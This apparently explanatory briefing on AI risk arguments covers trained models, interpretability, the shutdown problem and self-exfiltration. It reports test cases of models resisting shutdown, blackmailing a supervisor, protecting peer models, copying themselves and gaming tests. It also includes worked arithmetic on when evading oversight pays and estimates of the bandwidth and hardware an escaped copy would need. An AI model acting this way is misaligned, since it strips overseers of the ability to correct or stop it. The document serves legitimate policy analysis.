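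Suppose that the person who supplied the example wanted a model that adds four. Since 2 + 4 is also 6, the trained model still has almost no error. But given x = 5, it answers about 15 instead of 9. Checking the model against its training data would not reveal the mistake, because that one example fits both multiplying by three and adding four. The racing system that veered towards the coin had made the same kind of mistake. Developers of real models use far more examples, which rule out far more mistakes, but a model with billions of weights can also fit those examples in far more ways.

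The toy model is misleadingly easy to interpret. Anyone who reads its weight of 2.984 can see that it roughly triples its input, but a large model has no single weight that means "be polite" or "speak French". According to the textbook Deep Learning with Python, training on text leaves it with "millions of potentially useful mini text-processing programs". These programs are not labelled or listed anywhere.

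A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one method, in which developers refine an existing model for a particular purpose using a much smaller amount of specially chosen data. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

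With reinforcement learning, developers need to know how to score an answer but don't need to know the right one, so a model can acquire skills its trainers lack. It can also learn something they did not want, because the procedure reinforces whatever earned the score. If a program awards a point whenever a piece of code passes its tests, a model can earn the point by fixing the code or by finding a way to alter the tests.

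### The mistake that the phrase corrects

Most people picture software as a set of instructions that somebody wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives Microsoft Word as an example and contrasts it with language models. Someone who thinks of AI as written instructions too will assume that if a chatbot deceives its user, an engineer told it to. García Martínez found that parliamentarians believed this and were very surprised to learn that engineers don't program AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. She also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who in February 2025 met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model to see how it works.

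The belief that programmers write an AI system's behavior into its code matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. If someone had written deception into the code, an investigator could find and delete the line and discipline whoever wrote it. A trained model has no such line. Its developers can train it further until the deception stops appearing, but they can't easily tell whether it is gone or now occurs only in situations they haven't tried.

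Ordinary software also behaves in ways its programmers didn't intend. Programs crash, and large old ones contain parts that nobody at the company understands any more. But unlike AI developers, a programmer who looks for the cause of a crash can usually find it, explain it to a colleague and know that the repair will hold. So AI systems differ from ordinary software in degree, though the difference is very large.

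Advocates therefore infer that developers have to test a model to find out what it does, since they cannot tell from the code how it will behave. The inference is sound, but a deceptive model could pass the tests. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where you can learn something from how he answers but the method is obviously unreliable.

People who agree that developers grow AI systems and do not understand them still disagree about what governments should do. García Martínez wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and she wants a ban on superintelligence, which she thinks nobody can develop safely. Amodei wants companies to disclose their safety practices, and he favours restricting chip exports to China to give researchers more time. He argues against requiring companies by law to examine the inside of their models,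 at least for now, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require.

The demand for proof is also stricter than it sounds. If tests can miss deception and nobody can yet check the inside of a model thoroughly, no company could currently prove that a very capable system is safe. The requirement would in effect ban such systems until the science improves. Campaigners who want a ban would accept that, but legislators who think they are supporting a form of product testing should know it.

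### Does "grown" let the developers off?

Amodei compares developing an AI model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A plant's grower controls the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis. Developers similarly set the network's basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model then emerge in a way they poorly understand.

His list could be longer, since developers also write the examples used in later training, decide what reinforcement learning will reward, and give the finished model written instructions about how to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a long document that it calls a constitution. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking Amodei about reinforcement learning, used the phrase "build in these skills", which fairly describes designing tasks so that a model becomes good at, say, spreadsheets.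 If a chatbot is courteous and refuses to help with a crime, its developer worked to make it so. After training, the developer still decides whether to release the model, which tools to connect it to and how many people may use it.

One reasonable worry is that "grown" makes the companies sound like bystanders, because people don't usually blame a gardener for the shape of a tree. A company whose product had hurt someone might find it convenient to call the behaviour emergent, and its critics would have taught legislators to accept that description. Mind Matters (2025), a website sceptical of large claims about AI, questions whether "grown" is the right word for the technology. One of the questions for Clearer Thinking's October 2025 interview with Soares was what growing these systems means for companies' accountability.

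Campaigners draw the opposite lesson from the phrase. People who breed dangerous dogs or keep bacteria in a laboratory can't predict everything the animals or bacteria will do, so we expect them to keep good fences and locked doors. On this view, a company that releases a system without knowing how to prevent it from deceiving people has made a choice and can be held responsible for it. García Martínez's demand for proof before release rests on the same idea, since it makes safety the developer's responsibility.

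This reply seems right to me on the moral question, and it also helps with a legal one. Whether a company took reasonable care is a separate question from whether anyone intended the harm, and "grown, not built" bears mostly on intention. But the reply works only if the briefer gives it, because a legislator who remembers only "AI is grown, not built" won't have a company in mind. "Companies grow AI, they don't write it" is two words longer and names the people responsible.

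### How much can researchers see inside a model?

Some advocates have gone further than García Martínez, claiming that researchers have "no idea" what happens inside neural networks. When the host of Clearer Thinking objected in 2023, Leahy conceded that the claim was somewhat exaggerated. It would be more exaggerated now because of interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do.

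Amodei, who worked in the field, writes that until about 2020 researchers mostly studied models that recognise images. They found individual neurons (units within the network) that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels, and they could see how some of these were connected. For example, the car neuron became active when the wheel neurons were active in the lower part of the picture. Language models were harder to interpret. A few neurons stood for one word or idea, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated ones, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

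Anthropic's researchers, and others working in parallel, addressed this with the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing. It finds combinations of neurons that together correspond to a single concept, called a feature. One feature stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can check that a feature affects what a model does by increasing its activation. When Anthropic's team did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

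By 2025 the researchers could also follow some chains of features, which they call circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas and then, together with one for "capital", a feature for Austin. The researchers also found circuits that choose rhymes in advance when the model writes poetry. In another exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike an inspector looking at a new model, though, those teams knew there was a fault to find.

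Amodei reports that his colleagues found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Thirty million is 3% of a billion, which matches the figure he gave offhand on a podcast, although he may not have arrived at it this way. If he did, the 3% is the number of features found in one model divided by a guess at the total. It leaves out how the features interact, which is most of what a safety inspector would want to know, and the model is now several generations old. The figure is not a sound estimate, in late 2026, of the share of AI that its makers understand.

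No better percentage has replaced it, and it is doubtful that one could, because understanding a model is not a single quantity. The goals Amodei set in April 2025 are a better guide to the state of the work. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would be a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced systems. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. He also hopes the research will give Anthropic a commercial advantage, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some care.

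Researchers also still lack a fundamental understanding of why training works so well, as Poggio (2026) acknowledges at the start of *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft the MIT scientist wrote with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. Someone who could trace every circuit in one model might still be unable to predict what the next, larger one will learn.

Advocates can therefore defend a weaker version of their claim. Researchers can read parts of what happens inside a model, and their methods are improving, but according to the accounts above, nobody can examine a whole model and certify that it has no dangerous tendencies. This is less striking than "black box", but it holds up if a legislator asks about the Golden Gate Bridge research.

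### From unpredictable to dangerous

Mind Matters reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to three steps: companies grow modern AI, whoever grows something loses control over what it becomes, and the resulting minds will develop their own desires and probably kill us in pursuing them. The second step, as stated, is false of most things people grow. Farmers cannot explain how a wheat plant builds itself, but they control wheat well enough to feed billions. Amodei similarly says that people understand, and sometimes control, economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail.

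One reader of *The Compendium* raised a sharper objection in a comment to Leahy and colleagues. A country's generals could seize power if they wanted to. Nobody controlled how they were raised, and nobody can read or edit their minds, whereas developers can do at least some of this with AI models. If opacity alone made powerful agents dangerous, the reader argued, coups would be far more common.

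Another commenter answered that a coup needs the cooperation of many people. A general who tried it would have to organise his forces before the police or other officers stopped him, and then govern without legitimacy. On this account, generals behave well because of the people around them, which suggests that the important question about an AI system is whether it faces similar constraints. Soldiers can refuse an order, but the workforce of identical copies that Fenwick and Qureshi describe might share whatever goal the original had, and then no copy would have a reason to refuse. A listener who has been told only that AI is grown has not heard this argument, which is about numbers and power.

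Training also produces a lot of unplanned behaviour that nobody minds. No engineer programmed a model to choose its rhymes in advance, and it learned to do so through the same procedure that led other models to hack a chess program. We can't tell whether a behaviour will be harmful just from knowing that it was unplanned. We also need evidence about what kinds of goals training tends to produce and how often they are harmful.

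In 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in the real world, though researchers had made models lie under somewhat artificial conditions. That assessment needs checking again after the Hugging Face break-in, which came fifteen months later. He called the case that models will come to seek power "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing, and he sympathised with both. He also noted that if nobody can see inside a model, nobody can catch it planning something terrible or show that it isn't.

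Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book make much the same complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables and analogies where it needs evidence. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises. A reviewer for Lawfare thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls the claim that a misaligned AI would succeed the weakest part of the argument, because its writer expects keeping control of AI to be much easier than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

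These critics can all accept that companies grow their models. That claim supports only the second step of the five-step argument, and only as a possibility. The one-weight model that tripled its input when it should have added four had, in a sense, learned the wrong thing, but it was harmless because it could only give a wrong answer to a sum. An unintended goal becomes dangerous when the system can act in the world and the goal gives it a reason to keep going after people try to stop it.

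## Why does planning over long periods matter?

A model that only answers questions can do harm only through the people who act on its answers. If it can also send emails, run code or spend money, it can do harm directly. García Martínez therefore tells parliamentarians that companies are building agents as well as tools. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had given the same warning in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They wrote that companies were turning to general-purpose systems that act on their own and pursue goals, and that it took little to turn a tool into an agent. GPT-4 could not act by itself when it came out in 2023, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web, use other software, and design and carry out chemistry experiments.

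The phrase "not only tools but agents" is accurate but too broad. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest hotels is using a tool. If they give the same model a browser and a bank card and tell it to book one, they are using an agent. A law that covered all agents would therefore apply to travel booking as well as to systems that could threaten humanity. Researchers who worry about extinction are mostly concerned with very capable agents that have a long *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead a system weighs the consequences of its actions. A booking agent's planning horizon might end when the hotel confirms the reservation.

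### Reasons to avoid being switched off

Instrumental convergence, the third step of the extinction argument, connects long-term plans with danger. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version. Bostrom claimed that some intermediate aims would increase an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is the standard example, since an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue a goal such as improving a website.

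Bostrom's claim is about what would be useful to an agent, but advocates need a claim about what the agent will do. Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that deriving the second claim from the first takes several more premises. An agent can have more than one goal. If it wants to improve the website and also to respect people's wishes, resisting shutdown serves the first goal at the expense of the second, and we can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each.

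Advocates also need the claim to hold when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would set back many goals. An agent that wanted a shop to prosper would fail if everyone died, because the shop would have no customers. Thorstad thinks advocates have to assume either that dangerous agents would place no value on things like human welfare, or that they would often care more about their other goals than about avoiding catastrophe. Either assumption could be true of some future system, but neither follows from Bostrom's claim.

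### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why the planning horizon matters so much. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step of its task, and its only goal is to get as many points as possible. Before each step, there is a 5% chance that its operators permanently shut it down. At the start, the agent can give up 2 points to evade their oversight, after which they can't shut it down.

If the agent accepts oversight, it completes the first step with probability 0.95, the second with probability 0.95² (0.9025), and the third with probability 0.95³ (about 0.857). Over a three-step task, it expects about 2.71 points. The risk of shutdown lowers its expected score by about 0.29 points, so it would be foolish to give up 2 points to remove that risk. Over n steps, the agent expects 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ points, which equals 19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

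| Steps in the task | Expected points if it accepts oversight | Expected loss from shutdown | Points if it evades oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 9 | 7.03 | 1.97 | 7 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 2.38 | 8 |
| 20 | 12.19 | 7.81 | 18 |
| 100 | 18.89 | 81.11 | 98 |

At nine steps, accepting and evading oversight have almost the same expected score, and from ten steps on the agent does better by evading. Its goal is the same throughout, and it has no wish to survive for its own sake. An agent that accepts oversight can never expect more than 19 points, however long the task, while one that evades it keeps earning points, so the incentive to evade grows with the length of the task.

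A long task does not create this incentive by itself, because the agent may still have a short planning horizon. Suppose that the agent values each step at 80% of the one before. Even an endless task is then worth only 5 points to it if there is no risk of shutdown, and 3.96 points if there is. Evading shutdown would gain the agent 1.04 points, which is less than it would lose by evading, so it never evades.

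The original agent would evade oversight on any task of two steps or more if it lost only 0.1 of a point by doing so, instead of 2. A short planning horizon therefore protects the operators only when the agent loses a fair number of points by evading.

### What if the agent minds disobeying?

The example's most contested assumption is that the agent only maximises its total and puts no value on obeying. If it instead counted disobedience as a loss of 10 points, on top of the 2 it already loses, it would evade only on tasks of 26 steps or more. Any fixed penalty raises the task length at which the agent starts to evade, but the agent still evades on long enough tasks. An agent that would not disobey for any number of points would never evade, but its developers would have to instil something closer to a rule than a penalty.

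In 2024 another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, proved a general version of the result, which Thorstad sets out. Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Given six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that would rather be off will press the button itself. Five of the assumptions are familiar ones about consistent choice, though some philosophers reject them. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

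Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate what this leaves out. When the dog picks up something on a walk, he would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he would rather drop it, and he does. An agent with preferences like these could want very much to finish its task and still stop on request. Developers train today's models to follow instructions, which presumably gives them somewhat similar preferences. Nobody knows how well those preferences would persist in a much more capable system that worked on its own for months.

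### A proposal to ban the most capable planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell begin with systems trained by reinforcement learning. If developers tell an advanced system to maximise its reward, and at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. They argue that the same incentive arises for "long-term planning agents" in general, and they want governments to act before anyone finds out whether such agents would act on it.

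The computer scientist Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, discussed the definition on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The goal need not be harmful. Cohen accepts that some such agents could in theory be "magnificent", but says that nobody has a solid understanding of how to make one.

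Cohen and colleagues think that testing each system before approving it, the obvious alternative to a ban, would be unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable planner. If testers give the system a real chance to escape control, it may take it. If they fake the chance, they can't rule out that the system behaves well only because it has noticed the chance is fake. Cohen worried that such tests might work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, until a system could recognise them.

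"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" proposes that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. To set the threshold, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating how much computation and what kind of training would produce them. He acknowledged that this method was crude. His rough guess for a safe amount of computation was ten to the power of "20 something" arithmetic operations, or maybe thirty-something, a range that spans a factor of about ten billion. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he expects even a perfect imitator to act no more competently than the people it copies.

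Cohen expects such a law to cover some harmless systems and thinks better research could reduce their number. A larger difficulty is that the amount of computation used in training does not measure how far ahead a system plans. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, considers computation thresholds insufficient and would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes Cohen and his co-authors' warning seriously but advises developers to be very cautious rather than calling for a ban.

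Developers could also limit how far ahead an AI plans. Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and seeks only the reward it gets before the door opens. It might understand how its actions would affect the rest of the world, but those effects would come too late to change its reward. Cohen admits that such an agent would be awkward to use in business. In the summary of a talk at the University of Maryland, he says that this and other solutions appear to unavoidably make systems less capable, and concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. A legislator who backs such limits is therefore asking companies to give up capabilities they could sell.

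### METR's time horizon is a different thing

Briefings can easily confuse how far ahead an AI agent plans with its *time horizon*, a well-known measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Fenwick and Qureshi cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. They say that longer tasks need longer and more complex plans, and that "in this sense" AI systems will have long-term goals. They define "goals" carefully, as modelling outcomes and taking steps to reach them. But a legislator who hears that AI's time horizon is growing exponentially may well think that METR has measured how far into the future AI systems plan.

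METR's time horizon measures how hard a job a model can do, by the hours a skilled person would need for it. The model may take far fewer hours, so the time horizon is not how long it works unattended. It also isn't how far ahead the model plans. A person can fill in a pension form in five minutes while thinking about the next thirty years, and a translator can spend a month on a novel without caring what happens to it after delivery.

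A model's 50% time horizon is the length of job it finishes about half the time, which is a poor success rate for most employers. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every six or seven months over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A briefer in late 2026 can therefore say that the best models have time horizons beyond what METR's test can reliably measure,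 but cannot give a precise figure for them.

The measure is still relevant to the first step of the extinction argument, which relies on demand for systems that can do long jobs. Training a model on long tasks might also lead it to give weight to results further in the future. Evidence of this has to come from how models behave when their task conflicts with an instruction to stop.

### What models have done in tests

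In 2024, Apollo Research ran the experiment that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians, using models that developers have long since replaced. According to *Shutdown resistance*, an online summary of such experiments, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5% of these staged trials and tried to copy its core files to a new location in 2%.

Anthropic's 2025 experiment is more memorable. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the researchers' finding that, in at least some cases, models from all developers resorted to harmful behaviour when that was the only way to achieve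 their goals or avoid being replaced. The memo also says that "AIs are willing to kill their operators". It quotes the researchers' own sentence, which limits this to a majority of models in an "artificial setup", but a legislator who repeats the line is likely to leave out that qualification.

Palisade Research has done the largest study of shutdown resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The researchers asked each model to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted it as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and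 GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Those models had not been told to accept the shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. In some versions of the experiment with an explicit instruction, the rate was as high as 97%.

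Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* reports that Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade's findings at a US House hearing. He said that the AI had sometimes chosen to further its own goals rather than "the goals of the people that wrote the code". Nobody had written the behaviour into code, but the more important inaccuracy is that the models were pursuing a goal the researchers had given them, which was to finish the maths problems. Because this task takes minutes, the result is evidence that a model can resist shutdown to finish a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but not evidence of long-term goals. The models also had nothing to lose by resisting, so the test resembles the version of the worked example in which evasion has little downside and brings a benefit almost at once.

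In a newer experiment, described in Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would also protect each other (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Fortune). According to Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, they tested seven leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI system. In one scenario, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The researchers call the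 resulting disobedience "peer-preservation". Instrumental convergence does not obviously explain it, since a model loses nothing if a different system goes offline. The models may have been imitating loyalty in human writing, which would be a quite different problem from the one briefers describe.

### Did the tests invite the behaviour?

The usual objection to these experiments is that the researchers gave models conflicting orders and then called the result a drive for survival. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on its own Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a close copy of Palisade's maths task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports that the model went straight ahead with the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when nobody had told it what to do, and in 84% when its instructions said in advance that it should comply. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade,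 counting a model that merely looked around first as failing to comply.

Google DeepMind's researchers then told the model that the shutdown instruction took precedence over everything else, and that it should carry on requesting problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when they told it that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than an innate survival drive. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they accept that the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

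Gemini's written reasoning suggested another weakness of the test. In 89% of the cases where Gemini was told to comply and did not, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the test as a puzzle may resist shutdown as the apparent solution.

Thorstad adds that nobody in Palisade's study asked a model to do anything harmful, let alone catastrophic. The study covers one kind of task, and Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remained after the researchers gave clear instructions. He thinks the results for the other twelve models are, if anything, evidence against widespread resistance.

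A commenter under the DeepMind post thought the team had missed the point, because the models did work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish but gave more weight to a clear instruction. The commenter argued that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with some task, and that training on longer tasks will probably strengthen this kind of reasoning. A co-author replied that a model might avoid shutdown to finish a particular job, or because training had made it seek its own survival in general. The experiment showed only the first behaviour. The commenter answered that this behaviour was the whole worry, because a more capable system would notice that staying on helps with nearly everything.

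Both have a point, and they disagree partly about what the experiments were for. The experiments are poor evidence that today's models want to survive, but better evidence that a capable model can work out for itself that oversight is an obstacle to its task, which a legislator might otherwise take for science fiction. Real jobs also contain conflicting instructions, usually written by people less careful than DeepMind's researchers. The DeepMind team itself sees a risk of accidents when people use models as agents, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents in a test can do serious harm outside it. A briefer can safely say that models have resisted shutdown in tests and that clearer instructions usually stopped them.

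### Does useful AI need long-term goals?

If developers can sell useful systems that have only weak or short-term goals, they may have little reason to build the kind that Cohen wants to ban. Grace (2022) develops this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She grants that a perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single goal, would tend to seek control of everything. But a system can reliably push towards a result without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house very well, but it would never form a plan to take over the power company to keep the lights on.

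Employers might prefer AI systems that are not strong maximisers. Grace observes that they often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to workers who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers tend to do damage, customers will notice the smaller kinds of damage first, and the most profitable system will be one that pursues its user's aims only up to a point. She adds that even this system could go too far for everyone else, because some of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

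Grace argues that only a system that cares a great deal about the distant future has a reason to seize the world's resources. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess, for example, should not spend the game saving money for chess lessons. People make plans for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years, so companies may have little incentive to train systems that plan a century ahead. Training for fairly short-term goals might produce very long-term ones by accident, but Grace thinks it is unclear whether it would.

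She also doubts that agents must be much better than people who use AI as a tool. In her example, an AI agent that made art would be far faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. An agent would still have the advantage in tasks that need quick reactions, but the moment it takes to pick up a tool matters little for a large, one-time decision.

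Before ChatGPT came out, Grace sketched a future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turned one thing into another, like a text prompt into an image. That part has not happened, and companies now sell agents and compete over how long a job they can do. Fenwick and Qureshi also give a commercial reason for long-term goals, with the example of an AI chief executive whose goal is to improve a company's performance over many years. Still, Grace's main question remains open, because an agent that can work for a week would not necessarily do whatever it takes to finish. We cannot tell from METR's measure or the shutdown tests how strongly future systems will pursue their goals, or for how long.

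### When a takeover would be worth trying

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, has listed the conditions under which an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. He takes the danger seriously, and his list is useful to both sides because it shows how many conditions must hold at once.

Some of Carlsmith's conditions concern planning. The system must be able to make plans, its behaviour must come from those plans, it must stick to them, and it must consider takeover as an option. It must also care about the results of its actions over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, taking over the world would not help someone get coffee in five minutes, because it would take longer than that.

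The system must also prefer its best takeover plan to its best harmless plan. Whether it does depends on how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much more it would gain from one, how strongly it objects to the lying or killing involved, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it would mind failing. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the week with their family. World domination would let them check the paperclip over and over, but they would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction, so they don't attempt it.

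The worked example can include the risk of failure. Suppose an attempt to evade oversight sometimes fails, and failure means immediate shutdown with no points earned. On a 20-step task, the agent expects 12.19 points if it accepts oversight. If it tries to evade, it expects 20 points multiplied by its chance of success, minus the 2 points it loses by trying. It should try only if its chance of success is at least 71%, or about 96% on a ten-step task. An agent that is quite likely to succeed may therefore still do better by accepting oversight.

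Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends on takeover being very easy. If a system could take over by many routes and was almost certain to succeed, even a slight preference for power would be enough, because it could choose a route that avoided whatever it objected to and would not need to consider failure. He finds that prospect extremely scary. If takeover is difficult, all the other considerations matter again, and developers can influence several of them, for instance by training a system to object to deception or by making an attempt more likely to fail.

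He thinks advocates have neglected these less powerful systems, which will probably come first and which people could use to make later systems safer. A weaker system's incentives depend heavily on whether its operators can switch it off, which they can do only while they control every computer it runs on.

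## Could a model escape its developer's control by copying itself?

When legislators hear that an AI system might resist its operators, they tend to ask why nobody would just switch it off. Many of the researchers in Field's survey had the same thought. Advocates answer that a model consists of files, which a system could copy to someone else's computers and run there, where its developer couldn't switch it off. They call this *exfiltration*, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of its developer's systems by an outsider, an insider or the model itself.

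The answer is sound, but it leaves out two more mundane difficulties. Operators have to notice that a system needs switching off, and they have to accept the disruption, which could be severe if a hospital or a power grid has come to depend on the system. Noticing was the difficulty when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026.

### Four events that people call escape

People can steal a model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public message board, and Meta could not get them back. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model whether or not the developer approves. The advocates' worry about exfiltration therefore concerns "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private.

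A model can also get out of its *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems during testing. Several models did this in 2026. The word "escape" is misleading here because the weights can stay where they are, just as a hacker can break into a bank's network without leaving his bedroom, where the police can still stop him.

Advocates who warn of escape usually mean a model copying its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. The public evidence comes from tests, such as the Apollo Research trials in which OpenAI's o1 occasionally tried to copy itself. No model is publicly known to have done so outside a test.

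Even then, the copy would only be a file. To do anything, it would have to find machines to run on, pay for or steal them, and survive attempts to remove it. Nobody has publicly reported a copy that sustained itself like this either, though researchers have tested models on some of these steps.

Better security for model weights would hinder both a thief and a model that tried to copy itself. It would not have protected the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, because the agents did not need to move their weights to carry out the attack.

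### What copying would take

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so sending the model means sending eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, that takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so one trillion is only a round number, but a model ten times larger would still take less than a day to send.

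| Speed of the connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Judging by the lower rows of the table, a developer could defend against this by limiting how fast data can leave the place where it keeps the weights. A thief or a model would then need days or weeks to copy them out, giving staff much longer to notice.

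Running the model is harder, because a computer can only do so at a useful speed if the weights are in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, a terabyte needs 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 of them, so at least 13, and in practice more, because intermediate results also take up memory. These chips have to exchange data very quickly, so they are normally together in a data centre. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the minimum to seven, usually with some loss of quality.

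If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, thirteen would cost about $19,000 a month. A government or a large criminal gang that had stolen a model could easily afford that. A copy on its own would have to earn the money, open accounts and pass identity checks, or else take over machines whose owners might notice that their most expensive chips were in use.

Copying is therefore the easier part. An escaped copy would also start far behind its developer, which could run the same model on vastly more hardware. The army of copies that Fenwick and Qureshi describe would need whole data centres, which companies would willingly build and fill with copies. An escaped copy with 13 accelerators would have far less hardware, although it could rent more if it could earn or steal money.

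### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how much of the work of self-copying a model can do. Its RepliBench tests divide that work into four parts: obtaining the weights, acquiring money or computing power, setting up a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. An agent attempts one small piece at a time in a controlled setting, and testers count how often it succeeds. When the institute published the tests in April 2025, the best models could do many of the pieces but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that lasted. The success rate of the best models rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

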